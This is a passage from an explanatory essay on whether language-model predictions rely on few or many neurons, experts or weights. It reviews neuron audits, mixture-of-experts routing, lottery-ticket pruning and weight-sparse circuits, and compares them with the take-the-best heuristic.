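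Cammarata, who co-wrote the study, had made a broader case for interpreting single neurons a month earlier. Interpretability researchers had largely given up on single neurons because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2023 an Anthropic team scored neurons in a small model for interpretability, and the median neuron got 0 points out of 14. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. By contrast, his audits of Qwen3-32B found that roughly 90 percent of neurons' positive and negative sides had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained.

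His explanation is that during training, a neuron comes to detect cases related to the ones it already detects. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron detected two unrelated things. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, mentions another of Cammarata's arguments, that when he forced layers to use very few neurons, the neurons seemed to stay interpretable and did not take on unrelated concepts.

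The 90 percent figure depends on how much weak activations count. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this and says the number also depends on what counts as one thing. The scoring method matters too. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a language model described a neuron and then used the description to sort 20 new examples into active and silent. Neurons from a model that allows only the strongest few to be active scored 0.866 on average, 43 percent better than those of an ordinary model with the same loss. The ordinary neurons therefore scored about 0.61, where guessing would give 0.5. Either those neurons were much less clean than the ones Cammarata examined, or short automatic descriptions miss a lot of what neurons do, or both.

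For a single prediction, what a neuron does at that moment matters more than the full range of what it can do. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of cases.

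Goodfire's sparsity result may not carry over to dense models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee) found that neurons inside experts respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in dense models, and that the gap widens as each token goes to a smaller share of the experts. This difference does not establish how many neurons a prediction needs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a different concern about the choice of test text. People want to interpret models partly to catch harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, but average loss over ordinary text might barely change even if the dropped activations were essential in a few rare cases.

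### The count across 23 models

inneratom-ai applied Goodfire's 2.9 percent as a fixed budget to 23 open models, 17 of them dense and six of them mixtures of experts. Gemma 3's pattern, a falling share of neurons needed but a rising number, held in all four dense families.

| Family | Parameters | Rise in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise in neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
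| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers of 2,048 neurons, about 37,000 in all, and needs 37.9 percent of them, or about 14,000, for one prediction. The largest has 62 layers of 21,504, about 1.33 million in all, and needs 21.5 percent, or about 286,000. The total grows 36-fold while the share needed falls by less than half, so the number needed grows about 20-fold. Greater depth explains only part of this growth, because the average number needed per layer also rises, from about 780 to about 4,600.

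The number of neurons needed for one prediction grows more slowly than the number of parameters in every model family. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 52,000 neurons per billion parameters, and the largest needs about 11,000.

inneratom-ai also recounted Goodfire's own model. Leaving the shared expert untouched means keeping all its neurons, so they belong in the count. With them included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons and not 7.8 percent. That fits a shared expert with 512 neurons: 320 + 512 is 832, out of 4,096 + 512, or 4,608. If all 4,608 compete for places on equal terms, the model needs 12 percent to stay within the same budget, about 550 neurons per layer. It is still a sparse model by this test, but it needs about half as many neurons again as the headline share implies. It is also sparser than any size of Gemma 3, perhaps partly because the router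 has already sorted the tokens among the experts.

### What a 2.9 percent rise costs

A 2.9 percent rise in loss is larger than it sounds, because language models improve by small steps in loss and each step takes more training compute than the last. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) proposed a more informative way to measure such a rise, by how much less training compute would have produced a model with the same higher loss. He applied it to sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a longer list of features. Inserting one into a model often raised the loss as much as cutting the model's training compute to less than a tenth would have.

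The same conversion works for neurons. According to the Chinchilla scaling curve, which DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, the loss of a well-proportioned model is roughly

L = 1.69 + k / C⁰·¹⁵⁴

where C is training compute and k is a constant. No amount of compute removes the 1.69. At a loss of 2.0, the removable part is 0.31. A rise of 2.9 percent adds 0.058 and makes this part 1.19 times as large. The curve gives that loss to a model trained with about a third of the compute. If the loss starts at 2.2, the answer is a little under half, and if it starts at 1.9, it is a little over a fifth.

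These numbers are rough. The 1.69 applies to one dataset and one way of splitting text into tokens, and Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied to Bushnaq that the right curve for a given model is hard to find. Still, keeping only the strongest neurons probably loses the gains from a large part of the training compute. A model trained with a third of the compute is decent, and for many purposes the strongest 320 neurons may explain enough. But the discarded activations may explain what a strong model can do that a weaker one can't.

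On the other hand, the conversion counts all the damage as lost information, but some of it comes from removing neurons suddenly from a network that had no chance to adapt. Li and colleagues trained transformers that kept only the strongest activations throughout training, and with a reasonable cutoff these performed about as well as ordinary ones. Xu and colleagues' experiment with constant vectors also suggests that some of the damage comes from the sudden change.

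Larger models start from a lower loss, where the same percentage rise is equivalent to losing more training compute, so a fixed limit of 2.9 percent is looser for the largest Gemma 3 model than for the smallest. If inneratom-ai had set the limit at the same fraction of training compute for each model, the largest would probably have needed more than 286,000 neurons.

### Share or count

The share of neurons needed is the measure that matters for saving computation, since a model that needs 21.5 percent of its neurons could in principle skip the rest. It also indicates how selective a network is. Frugality, however, depends on the count. To use the Gemma 3 proportions, a scholar who consults 774 of the 3,600 books in a library is more selective than one who consults 38 of the 100 on a small shelf, but not more frugal. Gigerenzer and Goldstein also treat frugality as a count. Take-the-best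 looked up 5.9 cue values on average, and it would not have become more frugal if the person had known another hundred facts and ignored them.

The number of neurons is therefore the better measure of how much goes into a prediction, and by that measure large dense models use a lot. But any one prediction probably requires far fewer than 286,000. The test keeps the most active neurons, whether or not they affect the next token, and it keeps as many for "doesn" as for "Vermont". It also requires the model to preserve its probabilities for all possible next tokens, although a given prediction may need only the most likely token to stay the same. Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their effect on one behaviour, verb agreement, and needed only on the order of 100.

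The 2.9 percent budget is also relative to each model's own loss, so the 27-billion-parameter model has to meet a stricter standard than the 270-million-parameter model. The large model could need far fewer than 286,000 neurons just to match the small one. Some of the extra neurons may make its predictions finer.

A low count of active neurons would not make the decision noncompensatory. In a noncompensatory decision, the other neurons cannot outweigh the strongest one, however they combine. In Cetin and colleagues' two-billion-parameter model, a layer adds up the contributions of 24 active neurons on average, and the others can outweigh any one of them unless it contributes more than the other 23 combined.

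## Does routing to a few experts make a decision frugal?

In an ordinary transformer, training determines how many neurons are active, and the number can vary between tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, the designers replace the MLP block in a layer with many smaller MLPs, called experts, and add a router that picks a few of them to run on each token. This guarantees that only a small part of the network is active for each token, whatever the network learns.

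### From router scores to a weighted sum

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is one of the largest open-weight models. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper about running it efficiently, sets out what each of its expert layers does with a token:

1. Scoring: the router multiplies the 7,168 numbers that represent the token by a separate set of weights for each of 896 experts. A sigmoid function turns each total into a score between 0 and 1.
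2. Selection: the router adds a correction to each score and picks the 16 experts with the highest results.
3. Gate values: it takes the original scores of these 16, without the corrections, and divides each by their sum, so that the gate values add up to 1.
4. Output: the 16 experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its gate value.

Two shared experts also run on every token, without a gate. If x is the token's vector, the layer's output is

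y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x) + S₁(x) + S₂(x)

where the sum covers only the 16 chosen experts, gᵢ is an expert's gate value, Eᵢ is its output, and S₁ and S₂ are the outputs of the shared experts. Scoring is cheap. The router has about 6.4 million weights per layer, while a single routed expert has about 33 million.

Shared experts hold knowledge needed for all tokens, so the routed experts don't each have to store a copy. They are optional, and *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B as an example of a model without them.

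The corrections in the selection step keep the experts' workloads even. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) explains that without some form of balancing, training tends to settle on a few experts and leave the rest undertrained. Developers can add a penalty for uneven use to the loss, or slightly lower the corrections of overused experts and raise those of underused ones after each training step. The *DeepSeek-V4* report (2026) describes using both methods, with corrections that change by 0.001 at a time and a very small penalty against extreme imbalance within one text.

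Load balancing can override the router's scores. Suppose four experts score 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and the router picks two. Without corrections, it picks the first two, with gate values of 0.57 and 0.43. If the second expert has a correction of −0.15 because it was overused, its score drops to 0.45 and the third expert runs instead.

### What the designers impose

Three of the leading open-weight models of 2026 activate 3 to 5 percent of their parameters on each token. The parameter totals come from *Kimi K3* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

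| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 42 billion | 5.1% |

The designers chose k, the number of routed experts per token, so the network would have the same active share if it had learned nothing. These shares are therefore not evidence that training found frugal ways to decide. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, most layers have a learned router that picks 6 of 384 experts, but in the first three layers a fixed formula assigns the experts from the token's ID number. The active share is the same in both kinds of layer.

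Even a small share of a model's experts can contain many neurons. Each expert in DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 3,072 neurons, so six routed experts and one shared expert run 21,504 neurons per layer, the same number as in a layer of the largest dense Gemma 3 model. Kimi K3 runs 55,296 neurons per layer.

The router does not choose many of the active parameters. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives a count for a smaller model with 31.75 billion parameters, of which 3.31 billion are active. The six routed experts in each layer account for only about 1.38 billion of the active parameters. The other 58 percent, which include the shared experts and the attention blocks, are used for every token.

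### What the experts specialise in

Lasy and colleagues found that experts in two open models, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B, tended to handle many topics rather than a single field such as medicine or law. One expert, for example, handled both C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices. For each expert, they used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when a token would go to it, and sorted those features by meaning into about 50 topics. If an expert handled a single field, all 20 features would fall under one topic, while features assigned at random would cover about 17. In the deepest layer tested in each model, the average was 11.3 topics for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE.

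Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why one expert may handle unrelated topics. Unrelated topics rarely come up together, so they can share an expert's neurons with little interference. Load balancing may also contribute. If a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts to keep their workloads even. The second reason seems weaker for OLMoE, which was trained on batches of about four million tokens, presumably enough to cover many subjects.

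The neurons inside the experts specialise more clearly than the experts themselves. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons in six models by how much they contributed to the layer's output. They used nine groups of texts that differed in subject, language or format, and kept the top 6.25 percent of neurons for each group. Two samples from the same group shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons. Samples from different groups shared 15 to 24 percent, compared with about 6 percent expected by chance.

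Neurons that made the list for only one group were concentrated in certain experts. For a typical group, 13 to 23 percent of the experts held 66 to 83 percent of these neurons. The same experts received more of that group's tokens, by 4 to 26 percentage points, but they also held neurons for other groups. An expert can therefore matter a lot for medicine without specializing in it. Herbst and colleagues found experts in late layers that perform narrow tasks across subjects, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

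Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that specialisation is much less common than people believe. They sorted the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, into nine fields and recorded the routing in three models. In the layers they examined most closely, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received 30 to 70 percent of the routing weight across the fields. Words such as "the", "which" and "suppose" repeatedly went to committee members, while technical terms went to many different experts. Disabling the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite reduced accuracy from 39 percent to 12, 9 or 3 percent, depending on the layer.

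These results probably overstate how much the model relies on the same few experts. Wang and colleagues normally recorded the routing only at the last token of a question, and multiple-choice prompts tend to end in the same words whatever the subject. An expert could receive the last token of nearly every question and still receive only an average share of all tokens, as load balancing requires. Committee membership also depended on k. When Wang and colleagues lowered k from 8 to 6 in OLMoE, only 39 percent of the original members remained.

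The effect of disabling the committee is also hard to interpret. The model then got only 3 percent of four-option questions right, while random guessing would get 25 percent. It had largely stopped giving usable answers rather than just losing some knowledge, and the share of questions with no answer rose from 3 to 38 percent. Wang and colleagues did not systematically compare this with disabling other experts, so the damage may not be specific to committees.

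### What the router responds to

In the first layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the token's identity determines the experts by design. Learned routers depend on it less. For each expert in gpt-oss-20b, Lasy and colleagues listed the 100 tokens most often routed to it and used the list to predict routing in new text. The predictions scored 0.30 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, hardly better than the 0.26 from always predicting "yes". Written explanations based on the autoencoder features scored 0.49, which still leaves much of the routing unexplained.

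The surrounding text can change most of the experts chosen for a word. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared the experts chosen for "bank" in a phrase about a muddy river and in one about a central bank. The two sets overlapped by 14 percent at two of the three points measured and by 33 percent at the other, and the shared experts seemed to deal with grammar. This is one word in one model, but Zhou and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. The differences between their groups of texts mostly remained when they compared only tokens found in every group.

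The router is itself a compensatory rule, since each of Kimi K3's 896 scores starts as a weighted sum of 7,168 numbers. There is some evidence that routers combine many cues. Lasy and colleagues' predictions of routing generally got worse as they allowed fewer features per token. A layer that uses few experts may therefore depend on a choice based on many cues.

This prior sorting makes the neurons inside experts look simpler. A neuron that responds to both cricket the sport and cricket the insect will look like a sports neuron if it only runs on sports pages. inneratom-ai found that the neurons' strongest activations fall on just a few distinct tokens only when measured on the tokens that the router sends them. When inneratom-ai instead grouped the same tokens with k-means, which puts similar vectors together without using the router, the neurons in two mixture-of-experts models looked almost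 as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens.

The simplification is still useful for understanding the model, since the neuron never runs on the other tokens. But it means that the router has helped distinguish the cases. The result may not extend to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, because its choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. inneratom-ai had not yet run the comparison on that model.

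### Using fewer experts

If one expert usually determined the outcome, a model could do without most of the others. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tested this with 2,000 questions. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B answered 81.65 percent correctly with its usual eight routed experts per token, 79.05 percent with six, and 77.00 percent with four. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B lost no accuracy when reduced from ten experts to eight, and lost 2.1 percentage points when reduced to five.

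Earlier models were more sensitive to reductions in the number of active experts. *MoBiLE* (2025) reports that halving that number reduced a Qwen model's performance by 8.5 percent on school mathematics problems and 11.6 percent on short programming tasks. For OLMoE, the losses were 14.4 and 1.8 percent, respectively.

Average accuracy doesn't show how many individual answers changed. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from eight experts to four, accuracy fell by less than 5 points, but 166 correct answers became wrong and 73 wrong answers became correct, which together make up 12 percent of the questions. A further adjustment without retraining brought the four-expert version back to 81.30 percent, statistically indistinguishable from the original, but 99 answers were still newly wrong and 92 newly right. Some answers would change anyway, because a tiny numerical difference can change the course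 of a long written answer. But the four lower-ranked experts probably affected whether the model answered correctly on a fair number of questions.

Researchers have also removed experts, or parts of them, altogether. Lasy and colleagues mention work in which a model kept most of its programming ability after losing half its experts. Zhou and colleagues removed the quarter of routed neurons ranked least important across all their groups of texts, and six models kept 91 to 98 percent of their performance on average. Combining cuts that seem harmless separately may still do harm. In a small test with 100 prompts, *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) found that reducing the active experts from eight to six made no answers worse, but also blocking 40 percent of the experts in the late layers made 23 answers worse.

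One expert is usually too few. *ERMoE* (2025) varied how many experts an image classifier routed to and got the best accuracy with two. A single expert missed useful information that a second could supply. Experts beyond the second matched the input poorly and diluted the result.

The chosen experts' outputs can also push the decision in opposite directions. Suppose three experts have gate values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their outputs change the lead of "yes" over "no" by 2, −3 and −1. The expert with the largest gate value pushes towards "yes", but the weighted sum is 1.0 − 0.9 − 0.2 = −0.1, so together they push towards "no". The layer then adds the shared experts' outputs, which could reverse the result. So the layer is compensatory, but only among the experts that run, because it never computes the others' outputs.

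### A fixed budget is not a stopping rule

Take-the-best stops as soon as a cue distinguishes the options, so it looks up fewer cues on easy comparisons than on hard ones. Top-k routing has no such stopping rule. Kimi K3 runs 16 routed experts per layer for every token, whether the token is a predictable comma or the answer to a hard problem. It is like a person who looks up 16 facts about every pair of cities, choosing facts to suit the pair, and adds them up. Models can use more computation on a hard question by writing a longer chain of reasoning. DeepSeek-V4 has three modes for this, but it still uses six routed experts per layer for every token in the chain.

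Some designs let the amount of computation vary between tokens. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks the tokens that suit it best. A token may get several experts or none, depending on how it compares with the other tokens being processed, not on whether the network already has enough evidence to decide. In another design, some experts do no computation, so a token routed to one of them uses less computation.

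Early exit comes closer to ending a search at the first good cue. An early-exit network makes a provisional prediction at several depths. If a prediction is confident enough, for example if one token has a probability above 0.9, the network outputs that token and skips the remaining layers. In other variable-depth methods, a small router decides at each layer whether a token goes through the block or bypasses it along the residual stream. Both approaches can use less computation on the end of a stock phrase than on the first word of an answer, but attention blocks in the deeper layers need information about earlier tokens, which is missing if those tokens skipped the layers.

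Even early exit uses the evidence it has gathered differently from take-the-best. Take-the-best decides on the current cue alone, because the earlier ones did not favour either option. A transformer's residual stream retains what every earlier layer added. Suppose successive layers change one token's lead by 1, −2, 4 and 3, and the network stops once the lead exceeds 5. The lead goes from 1 to −1, 3 and then 6, so the network stops after adding four contributions, one of which reduced the lead. A fifth layer that would have contributed −8 never runs, so it cannot reverse the decision. With a lower threshold, a single layer could be enough to end the search, but its contribution would itself be a sum over thousands of neurons.

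## What does removing most of the weights show?

A mixture-of-experts model uses few of its weights on any one token, but keeps the rest because other tokens use them. Pruning removes weights by setting them to zero on every input. Researchers have long been able to prune 90 percent of the weights in many image classifiers without losing accuracy, provided they train the network a little more afterwards. This is good evidence that networks have more weights than they need, but much weaker evidence about how many weights a single decision uses.

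### Lottery tickets

A pruned network can work well, but a network that starts out equally sparse usually learns slowly and ends up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, described a way to find exceptions:

1. Give a network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Set a fixed share of the remaining weights, often 20 percent, to zero, choosing the ones already closest to zero.
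4. Return the surviving weights to their saved values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until few weights are left, then train the small network one last time.

If the small network matches the full one's accuracy in no more training steps, Frankle and Carbin call it a winning ticket, because its random starting weights were lucky. They found winning tickets in several image classifiers, which were small even for the time.

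| Network | Weights | Smallest share that matched the full network |
|---|---|---|
| Lenet (handwritten digits) | 266,000 | 3.6% |
| Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6 (small photos) | 1.7 to 4.3 million | about 2% |
| VGG-19 (small photos) | 20 million | 1.5% |
| Resnet-18 (small photos) | about 270,000 | 11.8% |

Moderate pruning even helped Lenet, which finished learning 38 percent sooner with 21 percent of its weights than with all of them. For VGG-19 and Resnet-18, the pruning procedure worked at high learning rates only if training began with very small steps that were then increased.

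The starting values mattered as well as the choice of connections. When Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but drew new random values, Lenet began to lose accuracy with 21 percent of its weights left, compared with 2.9 percent when they kept the original values. The winning weights moved further during training than the other weights did, which is evidence against the explanation that they started out close to their final values.

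The procedure failed on larger networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tried it on ResNet-50, a network that classifies photos from the ImageNet collection. The pruned network reached 73.7 percent accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network and barely above the 73.1 percent of a randomly pruned one. The pruned network matched the full one only when they reset the surviving weights to their values from about 5 percent of the way through training, which they call rewinding.

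To find out why, they trained two copies of a network from the same starting point, showing them the examples in different orders, and then mixed their final weights in various proportions. If the mixtures worked as well as the two copies, the order of the examples had not affected which broad solution training reached. Mixtures of two ResNet-50s trained from the random start did no better than guessing. At the most extreme sparsities they tested, pruned networks matched full ones only when rewound to a point in training after which the order no longer mattered. This suggests that the random starting weights aren't enough in a large network, and that the full network has to do some learning before a small part of it can be trained to match it.

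### How far language models can shrink

Repeated retraining takes too much computation for large language models, so the first successful methods pruned them in one step. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) removed 50 to 60 percent of the weights from models with about 175 billion parameters in under 4.5 hours on a single graphics processor, with little loss of accuracy. Simply deleting the smallest weights preserved accuracy only until about 10 percent of them were removed. They found that larger models lose less accuracy than smaller ones at the same sparsity.

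SparseGPT does so much better because it adjusts the remaining weights to make up for each deletion. Suppose two inputs to a neuron always have the same value x, and their weights are 2 and 1, so the neuron receives 2x + x = 3x. If we delete the second weight and raise the first to 3, the neuron still receives 3x, even though it was using both weights before. Inputs in real networks are rarely identical, but many are correlated, so the same kind of adjustment works approximately.

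One-step pruning fails at higher sparsities. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) pruned much further in *Hidden in Plain Sight* by removing weights in 50 small steps and training the model between steps. They ranked weights by an estimate of how much removing each one would raise the loss. The estimate depends on the weight's size and on how sensitive the loss is to it. The table gives results for Meta's Llama 2 7B. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

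| Weights removed | Perplexity, one step (SparseGPT) | Perplexity, gradual pruning with training | Rise in loss, gradual pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 5.47 | none |
| 70% | 26.02 | 7.52 | 19% |
| 90% | 1,514 | 11.60 | 44% |
| 95% | 5,619 | 13.48 | 53% |
| 99% | failed | 19.67 | 75% |

The gradual method took about ten hours on four graphics processors and used 524 million tokens of training text, while SparseGPT took 15 minutes on one processor. In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reduced the memory needed by training only a small, changing selection of the surviving weights. Their method prunes the same model on one processor and reaches a perplexity of 20.98 at 90 percent sparsity. Jang and colleagues' method reached 18.84 with the same amount of training text, but used four processors.

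These models are impressive given how much is missing, but even the 70 percent version's loss is 19 percent higher than the full model's. That is more than six times the 2.9 percent increase that Tigges and colleagues accepted when they zeroed weak neurons. Pruned models are also only slightly better than ordinary small ones. A Qwen2.5 model pruned from 1.5 billion parameters to about half a billion had a perplexity of 12.03, while a dense Qwen2.5 model with half a billion had 12.87. The surviving weights are therefore about as useful as those of a small model trained in the normal way, and are probably not a hidden core that accounted for the large model's performance.

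### Redundancy over a dataset

Because pruning removes the same weights for every input, its success depends on the dataset as a whole. If a network has 100 weights and each matters for a different 1 percent of inputs, every decision depends on a single weight, but pruning 90 weights ruins 90 percent of the decisions. If instead 90 of the weights do nothing and the other ten contribute to every decision, pruning can remove the 90 without harm. This second network is easier to prune, even though each of its decisions depends on ten weights rather than one.

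A network pruned to a tenth of its weights can use at most that tenth on any input. But this limit applies to the pruned network, which has adjusted to losing the other weights. The original may have been using those weights all the time, just as the neuron with two equal inputs uses both.

Average accuracy can also hide worse performance on particular inputs. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, found that image classifiers with very different numbers of weights had similar overall accuracy but behaved quite differently on a narrow subset of images. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, found that pruning can create or widen gaps in accuracy between groups. They attribute this to differences between groups in the size of their gradients during training and in how close their examples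 are to the decision boundary.

An example is close to the boundary when the considerations for and against an answer nearly balance. Suppose the deleted weights together can change one answer's lead by at most 1. Deleting them could then reverse a decision with a lead of 0.5, but not one with a lead of 5. The deleted weights therefore seem to do nothing on most inputs, although they sometimes decide close cases. Weak contributions behave this way under a compensatory rule. Unusual examples are more likely to be close cases because the network has had fewer similar examples from which to learn a clear answer, but neither result establishes that the lost cases are mainly rare ones.

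Evidence from language models suggests that pruning can remove weights needed to recall facts. When Jang and colleagues pruned 70 percent of Qwen3-8B's weights, its score on open factual questions fell from 25.9 to 14.4 percent. A weight that helps recall an obscure fact affects few tokens in ordinary text, so a pruning method that keeps average loss low will readily remove it.

The same model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 87.6 to 28.1 percent. In one example, it worked out an overtime rate of $12 an hour and then added $12 to the weekly pay without multiplying by the five hours of overtime. This drop is even larger, but the loss of rarely used weights may not be the reason. A modest loss of reliability on common steps could be enough to cause it. If a problem takes ten steps and the chance of getting each step right falls from 98.7 to 88 percent, the chance of a correct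 answer falls from 88 to 28 percent.

### When selection does the work of training

Pruning can make an untrained network perform a task, as well as shrink a network that already works. A mask specifies which weights to keep, and a mask that makes an untrained network perform a task is called a supermask. Researchers search for a good mask and leave the weights at their random values. Frankle and colleagues list several papers from 2018 to 2020 in which removing weights was enough to make an untrained network perform well. In one, Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues found a part of a randomly weighted Wide ResNet-50 that was smaller than a trained ResNet-34 but classified ImageNet photos just as well.

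The strong lottery ticket theorems explain why this is possible. Ankit Pensia and colleagues proved one of the best-known versions in 2020. It compares a target network, which performs some task, with a larger random network. The target has l layers of at most d neurons and uses ReLU. Its inputs have length at most 1, and no layer's weights can make a vector longer. The random network has 2l layers, with weights drawn independently and evenly from between −1 and 1, and its width is at least

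C · d · log(dl / min(ε, δ))

where C is a constant. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, some mask then brings the random network's output within ε of the target's on every allowed input.

The proof builds each of the target's weights from a sum of random ones. Suppose we want a weight of 0.5 and have the random numbers 0.62, −0.35, 0.21, −0.08 and 0.44. Keeping the first three gives 0.48. Five numbers have only 32 subsets, but 20 have more than a million, so each extra number greatly improves the best available match. This is why the required width grows only with the logarithm of the precision. The random network needs twice as many layers because it uses two to imitate each layer of the target. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) addresses the same question for attention, and cites related proofs for convolutional and residual networks.

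The theorem guarantees that a suitable mask exists but gives no quick way to find it, and it assumes that some network can do the task. Still, it suggests that someone who searches a trained network for a small part that performs a task may find one even if the network never uses that part for the task. Choosing what to delete can itself create a part that performs the task.

### Training with one weight in a thousand

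Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided some of these problems by keeping most weights at zero during training. They began with a dense transformer and gradually reduced the number of weights left nonzero after each step, keeping the same fraction in every weight matrix. In the sparsest models, each neuron could read from and write to only a few channels, the individual numbers that make up the residual stream.

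They tested the models on 20 simple tasks in Python code, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit consists of nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and edges, which are the nonzero weights that connect them. The search gives each node an adjustable number and keeps the node if this number is positive. Otherwise, it replaces the node's activation with its average over the training text. It adjusts these numbers to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes, without changing the model's weights. Their standard target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right token.

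At equal overall loss, the sparse models' circuits had roughly a sixteenth as many edges as the dense models'. Each circuit was sufficient by construction, since the model could do the task with every other part fixed at its average value. The circuits were also necessary, because performance was much worse when Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models, partly because many neurons stop responding during training. Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense models. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. But widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its ability and its interpretability.

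### Closing a string and counting brackets

The simplest circuit they describe has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In Python, text that starts with a double quotation mark must end with one, and the same goes for single marks. The model picks the right closing mark as follows:

1. Detection: in the first MLP block, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
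2. Search: an attention head in a later layer looks for earlier tokens on which the first neuron is active, and so attends to the opening mark.
3. Copying: the head copies the second neuron's value from the opening mark to the current token.
4. Choice: a positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single mark more likely.

A transformer is unlikely to come much closer to take-the-best than this circuit does. One cue determines the output, and the circuit contains no other cue that could outweigh it. But the task makes this easy, because its examples differ only in the type of opening mark. The circuit also uses only 9 of the 41 edges of its four main components, so those components may do other things in other contexts.

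Another circuit, which decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, works differently. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens to estimate the depth of nesting. A second head then checks whether this average is high enough for two brackets. With two open brackets among ten tokens, the average is 0.2, but among 40 tokens it is only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did, even without any pruning. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused errors. A simplified diagram of this circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but these few connections carry out a thoroughly compensatory rule, which adds up evidence from every token so far and lets many irrelevant tokens outweigh the relevant ones.

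### How real are the small circuits?

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits, and on the third only some of them did. However, the search could also find circuits for things the model did not do. In one task, predicting "he" or "she" after a sentence about a named person took a circuit of about 10 nodes. Drori then changed the target answers to "is" for men and "when" for women, and the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95 percent of the time. The results on supermasks would lead us to expect this.

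Some circuits also failed where the model succeeded. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. The examples Drori used for the search always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could get the right answer by using only the second person's gender and choosing the opposite pronoun. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81 percent of the time, but many circuits were almost always wrong.

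A small circuit can perform well even if it leaves out many weak contributions. Before the model scores the next token, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Deleting most nodes makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling magnifies whatever remains. Suppose 50 nodes each add 0.1 to the right answer's lead, for a total of 5. A circuit with five of them adds only 0.5, but if the rescaling magnifies this tenfold, the lead is 5 again. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits had to be much larger to perform equally well, which suggests that the smallest circuits had left out many nodes that contributed in the same direction.

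These problems do not rule out Gao and colleagues' account of the string and bracket circuits. They replaced deleted nodes with average activations, while Drori mostly used zeros, which gave smaller and possibly less faithful circuits. They also correctly predicted an error of the unpruned model, which is better evidence than a small circuit with a low loss.

### What the 16-fold gap implies

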